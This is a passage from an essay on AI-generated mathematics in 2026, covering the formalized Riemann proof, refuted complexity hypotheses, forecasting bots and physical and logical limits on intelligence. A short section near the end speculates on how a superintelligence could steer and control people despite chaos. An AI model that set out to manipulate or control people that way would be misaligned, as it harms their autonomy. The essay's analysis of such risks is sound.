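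No checker can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib had accidentally defined the zeta function as 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros, the theorem would have a very short proof, and every checker would accept it. People have to read the statement. Fortunately it is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines for all the statements together, and goes through them clause by clause. In ordinary notation, the statement for the zeta function is

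$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

Without the second condition the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because of how Lean handles functions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version left out the condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false only because of that choice. It took knowledge of the subject to see this risk, although the condition makes no difference in practice because the assigned value is not 0.

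### From 250,000 pages to a few hundred

Alpöge wrote in a note that a version of the proof in ordinary prose would run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Three days later he said the page count had been a "joke". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. At the same pace, that would still take about eight years to read. It is also three times the highest estimate for the length of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

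Much of that length comes from Lean's requirement that every step be proved. A formal proof can't refer to a textbook, so it has to include any theory that Mathlib lacks. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 percent of the code and that the rest builds tools for it. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how hard an argument is to understand. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and its companion paper take up about 130 journal pages, and specialists have understood them for thirty years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude put a proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days, using 13 million lines.

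The Riemann proof was also far longer than it needed to be. Volunteers tried to trim it by deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use, but this removed at most 8 percent and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels he ran accepted the compact edition.

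Jay converts 76,000 lines into fewer than 1,300 pages, but bases this on the joke figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 pages instead, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because each line of compact code contains more, but a determined reader could read either number of pages.

Several people have begun writing explanations. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is that a weighted sum over the primes stays below a certain limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), with *Y* as large as one likes. A zero to the right of the line with real part ½ would push the sum over the limit somewhere in such a stretch, so there are no zeros on that side. The zeros of interest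 come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none on the left either.

People still need help with the hard estimate. Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it rests the estimate on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists two later efforts: a 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that specifies which steps it takes on trust. In the first week, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that by 1 December Thorne, a number theorist, was explaining the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge. People had made a lot of progress in eleven days, but they don't yet have a full explanation.

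### Machine proofs that people can follow

Other machine-made proofs have been much easier for people to understand. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials with many inputs, each either 1 or −1. Roughly, if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies but always stays between 0 and 1, then at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. This limits how much quantum computers can gain on certain problems. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in November 2026 with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two proposers, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

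The invariant subspace problem is whether a certain kind of transformation must always leave something in place. In three-dimensional space, a rotation changes almost every direction but keeps its axis. Something similar holds for every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, if the space has at least two dimensions. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether it also holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which are used in quantum mechanics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed the proof checkers.

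A five-page paper can still take weeks to understand, and outside experts have had only a few days with this one. But these two results show that a proof found by a machine can be intelligible to people. They also suggest that a famous problem may go unsolved for decades even though it has a solution people can follow.

### Seven hundred papers at once

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, which would take a mathematician refereeing one a week nearly fourteen years to get through. Retraction Watch reported that month, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that the collection contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to a November post on the Xena Project blog,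 *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Somebody has to check the other 400 or so by reading them or by writing the missing code.

Machines can do some of this work. *Turing Agent* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system that completed the formal verification of three previously unresolved items from the collection. The system can also find simpler proofs and identify unnecessary assumptions in the original, so checking sometimes makes a result easier to understand. But McBurnett, who downloaded all the formal proofs in the collection and checked that they were internally consistent, admits that he understood none of them.

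Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had predicted this in a lecture that summer. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) separates proving a theorem from the later work of checking, explaining and publishing it, and of settling on the version that future students will learn. Tao argued that AI has sped up proving and checking, but that its record at explaining is "decidedly mixed". He also warned that too much polish may leave a text "easy to read and hard to learn from", because it removes difficulties that a student needs to struggle with.

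### Four bottlenecks

People may fail to absorb a machine's mathematics because the proofs are too long, the concepts are unfamiliar, there is too much of it, or nobody knows which results matter. These problems have different remedies, and the cases of 2026 show them to different degrees.

Within five days, the Riemann proof lost most of the length that had seemed to be the main obstacle to understanding it. The four-color theorem is a better example of length as an obstacle, since people have been trying to shorten its proof for fifty years. It may have no short proof. In that case people would know that the theorem is true and how the proof works, but would never have a reason for it short enough for one person to hold in mind.

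The Riemann proof also uses unfamiliar ideas, which may be the more lasting difficulty. An older proof of a related theorem relies on polynomials that vanish several times over at the same point, as (*x* − 1)³ does at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, an established technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand links. Alpöge predicted that this suggestion alone would make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs". But people invented theta lifts, as well as the other main tools listed in Naskręcki's atlas. Claude combined known concepts in a way that apparently nobody had considered, rather than using concepts that people can't form.

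OpenAI's October release shows the effect of volume most clearly. People would fall behind even if each manuscript were perfectly readable. Pagel counts about three famous open problems solved in a typical year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 claimed solutions in 2026, all with AI. Hiring more mathematicians or improving AI summaries would help with volume, but neither would help much with an idea no one could grasp.

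People have mostly decided for machines what matters, so it is harder to say how far machines can do this themselves. Mowshowitz reported in October, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for a century and a half. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points to a step that comes before any proof. Turing's 1936 paper became possible when he noticed that a clerk following a rulebook could be an object of mathematics, which nobody had set as a problem. None of these 2026 results tests whether a machine could do the same.

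None of them shows cognitive closure either. Establishing that would take years of failed teaching, and nobody outside Anthropic has had the Riemann proof for more than about two weeks. Most of the recent explanations are examples of mind extension, since AI systems drafted them under human direction. They may well give people representational access to the proof before anyone has an intuitive feel for it.

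### Whether a certificate is enough

The mathematician William Thurston wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, defends this view with examples from his own career. He became well known for proving a long-open conjecture, but he thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. The definitions let him prove a theorem he was proud of in only a few pages, and other people later used the same language in a 700-page book. He argues that mathematicians reward proofs because they are easy to count, although much of the value lies in the concepts that make proofs easy.

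De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. A reader who follows an ordinary proof has her own reason to believe the theorem and doesn't need to trust anyone. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because hardly anyone has personally checked the classification of finite simple groups, while anyone with a decent computer can rebuild the compact Riemann proof in an hour or two.

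Proofs written for experts to read also contain errors more often than experts would like. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Formal checking is clearly a better way to find out whether a theorem is true than having experts read the proof.

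For many purposes, people need to know only that a theorem is true, not why. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a fast way to test whether a number *n* is prime. If the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet *L*-functions, running the test with every base up to 2(ln *n*)² gives a certain answer, which takes about 106,000 runs for a 100-digit number. Until November this guarantee depended on an unproven hypothesis. A programmer can now rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is, and the same is true of the other theorems proved over the past century by assuming the hypothesis.

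The number theorist Pierre Deligne told Ruelle that a proof both ensures that a statement is true and helps people understand it by relating it to other statements. A certificate only ensures that the statement is true. Abel's six-page proof was more valuable than Ruffini's 500-page one, even setting aside the gap in Ruffini's, because later mathematicians could learn from it. Tao regards finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof" as the most valuable part of the process.

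The usual defense of understanding is that people need it to prove the next theorem, but that may be changing. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended Alpöge's method to many more number systems within ten days of the announcement, although the result still depends on three published theorems. If machines can build on each other's proofs before people understand them, human understanding may stop being necessary for progress. Thurston's view would still hold, but as a claim about the purpose of mathematics. Someone who studies primes to learn why they behave as they do gets very little from a file that 64 processor threads verified in three minutes.

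### Where no program can check the answer

With a machine-checked proof, mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true while they work out why. Other sciences have no equivalent guarantee. Ruelle describes a scientific theory as a match between a mathematical structure and a piece of reality that people have observed approximately. A program like Lean can check the structure, including whether a prediction follows from the equations, but not whether the structure matches reality.

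In July 2026, Malone asked in *AI's black box problem* what happens if AI produces physics that people can't or don't understand. A possible test case came on 25 November, when, Pagel reports, Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity after months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have wanted such a theory for a century because general relativity and quantum theory don't fit together. But the energies at which quantum gravity should become obvious are about 10^15 times higher than those in the largest particle collider, so direct experiments won't show soon whether the theory is right. Until some indirect test does, physicists have to judge the theory by understanding it.

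A theory that has passed every test so far is still less secure than a theorem. Newton's law of gravity worked very well for two centuries before astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning by 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than the law predicted. People who understand a theory know what it assumes, which gives them some idea of where it might break down. If they had only a machine's successful predictions, they would have to wait for one to fail to find out.

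An unexplained theory that works may win acceptance in physics sooner than an unexplained proof does in mathematics, even though the proof is far more likely to be right. Yang-Hui He, who works in both fields, began training neural networks in 2017 to predict properties of the complicated shapes that appear in string theory. He told Bischoff in *Can AI make mathematics more human?* that physicists were fairly easy to convince, since they already relied on computers and large datasets, while mathematicians were much more skeptical.

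## Limits that bind any intelligence

Limits that come from physics or logic apply to every mind, unlike the difficulty of following a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which depends on the reader. Some of these limits are so far above human ability that they hardly matter in practice, but others would stop a superintelligence almost as soon as they stop a person.

### Energy, speed and distance

Landauer's bound on the energy of erasing a bit, which came up earlier in connection with the brain's efficiency, depends only on temperature:

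$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the bound is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation uses about 240 million times the bound. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the bound would allow the chip to be more than 200,000 times as efficient.

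The bound also applies only to erasing information. Flipping a bit loses no information, since a second flip restores it, so the bound sets no minimum energy for it. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, cites a 1973 result by Charles Bennett that any computation can be done entirely with reversible steps.

There is a separate limit on speed. Hans Bremermann proposed one in 1962, and *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) describes it as the maximum rate of computation in an isolated physical system. It comes to about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle for energy and time, so Lloyd started from a later theorem instead. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant.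 A computer can therefore perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar} \text{ operations per second}$$

By *E* = *mc*², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

Nobody is likely to build this computer, because it would have to use all the energy in its own mass, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases, while keeping every part under control. But even at a trillionth of a trillionth of Lloyd's bound, a one-kilogram computer would perform as many operations per second as 500 billion brains, by Carlsmith's central estimate. The speed limit is therefore no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

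The speed of light matters more for a large mind. A signal needs at least 43 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. If that computer thought a million times faster than a person, the delay would seem like 12 hours, and its opposite sides would work together more like colleagues who exchange letters than like one mind. Lloyd's one-liter computer would have the same problem. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross its 10 centimeters, and in that time the machine would perform about 2 × 10^41 operations. Distance limits how much of such a machine's work can go into a single train of thought, though not how much work it can do in total.

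### Questions that no method settles

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that gives H a copy of D, runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever, so H would be wrong either way. More speed or memory wouldn't help H, because the argument doesn't depend on how much of either it has.

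Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that can decide whether any given program will halt. Particular cases are often solvable. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have known since November that this program would run forever.

Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A version of this follows from Turing's result. Suppose the axioms proved only true statements, including every true statement of the form "this program never stops". A computer could then run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never stops, which would solve the halting problem. Mathematicians can adopt a missing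 truth as a new axiom, but the larger system has gaps of its own. A superintelligence could prove far more than people have and still face the same kind of gap.

In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, Wolpert proved that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside it before that future arrives. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* describes a more general version of his result. It concerns "inference devices", which are anything that someone can set up, ask a question and get an answer from, including a bathroom scale or a person. Whatever the laws of physics are, such a device will get something wrong about the universe it belongs to. For example, if it is asked whether its answer to that same question will be "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

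Aaronson told Scientific American that the theorem had always seemed pretty obvious to him. It seems less damaging than it sounds, because the fact it guarantees may be contrived. A more ordinary example is a diner who hears a prediction that she will order soup and orders salad to spite the predictor. A superintelligence could avoid that failure by not telling her its prediction.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asks what a general predictor would have to be like. The predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and guesses the next digit. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. But every predictor fails on some sequence, because someone can write a program that runs the predictor to get its next guess and then outputs the other digit. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0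 and then always guesses the last digit it saw will be wrong every time on 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The program that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor itself, since it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip the answer. So a predictor *p* that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must itself be roughly that long:

$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

where *c* is a constant and *K* is the same Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter use to weight environments. Legg also shows that predictors only a little longer than *n* bits can do the job. This puts no ceiling on predictive power, but it does rule out a short master formula that learns everything. Mathematicians would also struggle to analyze very powerful predictors, because beyond a moderate level of complexity they run into Gödel's theorem.

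### Problems that double

Suppose there are *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule offers three ways to satisfy it, such as turning switch 4 on, switch 7 off or switch 9 on. Finding a setting that satisfies every rule is a famous problem called 3-SAT. The obvious method tries all 2^*n* settings, so each extra switch doubles the work. A millionfold faster machine can therefore handle only

$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 20$$

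more switches in the same time. The table shows how far exhaustive search gets in 80 years, generously assuming that each setting takes one operation.

| Searcher | Settings per second | Switches covered |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 31 |
| An H100-class chip | 10^15 | 81 |
| A chip a million times faster | 10^21 | 101 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10^50 | 200 |
| The Earth's mass at Lloyd's limit | 3.2 × 10^75 | 282 |

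A planet working at the limit of physics would manage about nine times as many switches as a person with a pencil.

A better method can do far more than better hardware. PPSZ, a randomized algorithm for 3-SAT named after its four inventors, takes about 1.31^*n* steps. For 100 switches that is roughly 5 × 10^11, compared with 10^30 for exhaustive search. A superintelligence might find a still faster method. How much faster depends on the minimum number of steps any method needs, and such lower limits are very hard to prove. The best-known conjecture about them is P ≠ NP, which would mean that no method for 3-SAT can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of *n*. It was still unproved on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96 percent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

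Computer scientists had no proof that certain well-studied problems couldn't be solved much faster, so they usually assumed this and worked out what would follow. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems showed that several of these assumptions were false.

### Assumptions that fell

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. Textbooks teach a method that takes about *n*² steps, and nobody had lowered the exponent in decades of work. All-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network, was similarly stuck at about *n*³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

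For a million numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps. Halving the steps would require 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376, even ignoring constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They expect better exponents, and according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), other researchers soon found faster algorithms for 3SUM, but the limit has moved very little so far.

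Mathematicians had proved that a method needs about *n*² steps if all it does is compare simple combinations of three of the numbers. That theorem still holds, but it was easy to mistake for a limit on every method. Claude's algorithm gets past *n*² by turning the problem into counting triangles in a network, which it does by multiplying matrices and skipping the parts of the product it doesn't need.

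The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, fell later the same month. It holds that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps for some fixed *δ* above zero. Researchers had based hundreds of results on it. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent is *n* divided by something that grows without limit, though very slowly, so it eventually drops below *δn* for every fixed *δ*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, formalized in Lean. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that needs no advanced mathematics, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The hypothesis is false, and so is a stronger version of it.

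*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. Take three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both. Because the rules share switch 2, we can't count the solutions to each rule separately and multiply. The algorithm adds a parameter, *T*, that gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3. The count is then 5 − 2*T*.

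With the dial at 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, and the formula gives 3 × 1 = 3. A point and a slope determine a straight line, so the algorithm uses the value 3 and the slope −2 at *T* = 1 to work back to 5 at *T* = 0, the number of solutions to the original puzzle. For large puzzles, the algorithm uses curves instead of lines and several dial settings at which the puzzle nearly splits.

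None of this helps with any puzzle that anyone could write down. For puzzles with only a few rules per switch, Dias and Lima calculated that OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm just tries every setting whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules.

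The result doesn't carry over to every hard problem either. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the best algorithms for the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through *n* cities) still take roughly 2^*n* steps.

A weaker hypothesis from 1990 may also survive. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. For 10,000 switches and ε = 0.01, such an algorithm would reduce 2^10,000 steps to about 2^9,120. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't improve on 2^*n* by enough to contradict the hypothesis, and most results based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents.

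These assumptions had rested largely on decades of failed attempts by capable people. Those failures are evidence about people as well as about the problems, so any limit that lacks a proof could turn out to be partly a human limit.

### A proved floor

The method taught in schools for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81. By 2025 it was down to 2.3713, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), and many researchers expected it to reach 2, where multiplying matrices would take hardly more work than writing them down.

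OpenAI proved in October that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. Its proof didn't construct the algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* does. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extend the bound to every field (a number system with ordinary arithmetic). On 24 November OpenAI completed the result with a 111-page paper, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent is exactly 9/4, so no mind can find a general method with a lower exponent.

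Matrix multiplication is one of the few problems outside games where we can measure how close people came to a limit. They had lowered the exponent 84 percent of the way from 3 to the limit of 9/4 before AI covered the rest. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes 10^12 operations by the school method, 3 × 10^9 with the best human exponent (from 2025), and 10^9 at the limit. At that size, a superintelligence could reduce the number of operations below the best human result by a factor of only three.

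Doğan and colleagues define the exponent by counting arithmetic operations on the matrix entries, and the lower bound applies to computing the full product of any two matrices. Someone who needs only some entries of the product may do better, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did for long, thin matrices.

Another lower limit on computation applies to the permanent, which is the determinant without the minus signs. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November that the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, whereas the determinant is easy to compute. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^*n* steps, far more than the proved minimum, so much faster methods or a much higher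 minimum may remain to be found.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Most of these limits apply to the hardest case of a problem, which may never come up. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. They needed far fewer than 2^85,900 steps, a number with 25,859 digits, because the layout of a real chip contains patterns that let them rule out nearly all the routes.

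Legg's theorem also leaves room for simple predictors to learn some complex sequences. A simple predictor that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever, even though the shortest program for that sequence is about a million bits long. The theorem shows only that no short program can learn *every* sequence of that complexity, and most of what people want to predict isn't designed to defeat the predictor.

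Some problems, however, are hard even in typical cases. Cipher designers choose keys at random so that nearly every case is as hard as possible, and an attacker who hasn't found a flaw in the design can't count on an easy key. There are also proved limits on typical cases. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem rules out one class of large quantum speedups on most random inputs, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

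People often settle for a good approximate answer to a hard problem, but even approximation has limits. In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for a whole series of optimization problems, guaranteeing an answer even slightly better than a standard technique provides is as hard as solving the toughest problems in NP exactly. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a better answer in every case, though one may still do better in most of the cases people care about.

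### Why forecasts run out

A chaotic system is one in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at δ₀ and doubles every *τ* days. After *t* days it is δ₀ × 2^(*t*/*τ*). If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the forecast horizon:

$$t^{*} = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose temperature measurements are off by 0.1 degrees, errors double every two days, and an error of 5 degrees makes the forecast useless. The forecast then stays useful for 2 × log₂ 50 days, or about 11. Measuring ten times more accurately extends this by only about a week, to 18 days. A 100-day forecast would need starting temperatures accurate to about four quadrillionths of a degree.

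If forecast errors double every two days, making the measurements a million times more precise extends the forecast by about 40 days, because a millionfold increase is about 20 doublings. The gain for the real atmosphere is probably smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), from AI Impacts, argues that even a superintelligence could not calculate the whole future, because no intellect can get perfect measurements. Pierre-Simon Laplace had claimed in 1814 that a vast enough intellect could do so if it knew the state of everything at one moment. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some error at the scale of atoms, and chaos can quickly enlarge that error to visible size. Detailed weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess from past climate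 records.

Heninger and Johnson note that chaos often leaves averages predictable. A forecaster can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on July 14. A superintelligence might find patterns in such averages that people have missed. In some systems, though, the averages themselves change chaotically, so they are unpredictable too.

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued for a stronger conclusion in 2016: uncertainty about the future fundamentally limits intelligent decisions, and therefore intelligence itself. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* grants that prediction has limits but replies that people may be far from them. Its best evidence is Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, which asked questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. Tetlock scored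 forecasts from 0 for perfect to 2 for confidently wrong; always answering 50 percent would score 0.5. In the first year, ordinary participants averaged 0.37 and the best group, the "superforecasters", averaged 0.25. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 81 percent every time. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead.

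That leaves plenty of room to outperform ordinary human forecasters on events within a year or so. This is consistent with Tetlock's earlier finding that experts predicting politics over longer periods did no better than people who simply read newspapers. Over decades, the limit on accuracy may be so low that expertise hardly matters.

### A tie between people and bots

Machines have caught up with very good human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that on questions from May to August the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

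Metaculus scores are logarithmic. A 20-point lead means roughly that if the bots gave the actual outcome a 50 percent chance, the professionals gave it 61 percent. With a 0.26-point lead, the professionals would have given it 50.13 percent.

The tie could mean that both teams have reached a ceiling, because the available information doesn't support better forecasts. It could also mean that the bots have only reached the human level for now and will go on to surpass it, as chess programs did. The small gap in two consecutive seasons is consistent with a ceiling, but two seasons are too few to show that progress has stopped. The professionals may have been improving too, especially if they use AI in their own work.

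Comparing the teams' individual forecasts could help show whether they have reached the ceiling. Two teams that both made the best possible use of the same information would give nearly the same probability on each question. If they tie overall but often disagree, neither is at the ceiling, because averaging their forecasts would beat both. For example, suppose one team assigns probabilities of 80 and 40 percent to the actual outcomes of two questions, and the other assigns 40 and 80. The teams tie, but their average forecast, 60 percent both times, beats each of them by almost 6 points per question.

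In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A single contest involves much luck, but this result and the 20 points that the bots gained in a year make it seem more likely that AI will overtake human forecasters than level off below them, at least on questions that resolve within months.

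### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might protect people from a superintelligence. If it can't predict how someone will respond, it will be harder for it to control them precisely over the long term. They note that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it is unsettled whether the brain as a whole does.

Even if the brain is chaotic, influencing a system often takes much less foresight than predicting it. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, and nobody can predict where it will be in a minute. Yet a motor can balance it upright if a controller checks its position hundreds of times a second and corrects each small error before it grows, which requires predicting only a fraction of a second ahead. A chess engine doesn't need to predict its opponent's next move, because it can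 choose positions in which every reply is bad. Advertisers can raise sales without knowing which customers will buy.

Steering a system works best when the results come quickly and a small push has an effect. To prevent a storm, someone would need to know which push would do it and have a way to push the air. A government that changes how schools teach reading may wait ten years to see the result, and by then many other things will have changed. A superintelligence running the policy would have to wait too, unless it could predict the result or find an earlier sign of whether the policy was working.

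## What an intellect beyond the human would consist of

Physics and logic limit every mind, but on many tasks those limits are far above human performance. Bostrom described minds that could surpass ours by being faster, collective or of higher quality. These categories are easier to compare with existing machines when split into smaller abilities: thinking faster, running many copies, sharing exactly what one copy learns, holding more in mind, knowing more subjects and forming new concepts. AI systems have already shown some of these abilities, while others are still extrapolation.

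### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The best documented case of many copies working together is the OpenAI run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is whether, under the equations of fluid flow, the speed of a fluid that starts out smooth can grow to infinity in a finite time. It can if a carefully chosen smooth force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit.

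According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. (Each agent was a copy of a language model that could run code, search a stored version of the internet and send messages.) They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them ran the whole time, and a person works 2,000 hours a year, the run amounts to

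$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 88}{2{,}000} = 440 \text{ working years}$$

This assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, but it could be worth much more. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 30 words a second for each agent, compared with two for a fast typist. The typist would need about 6,800 working years just to type it all.

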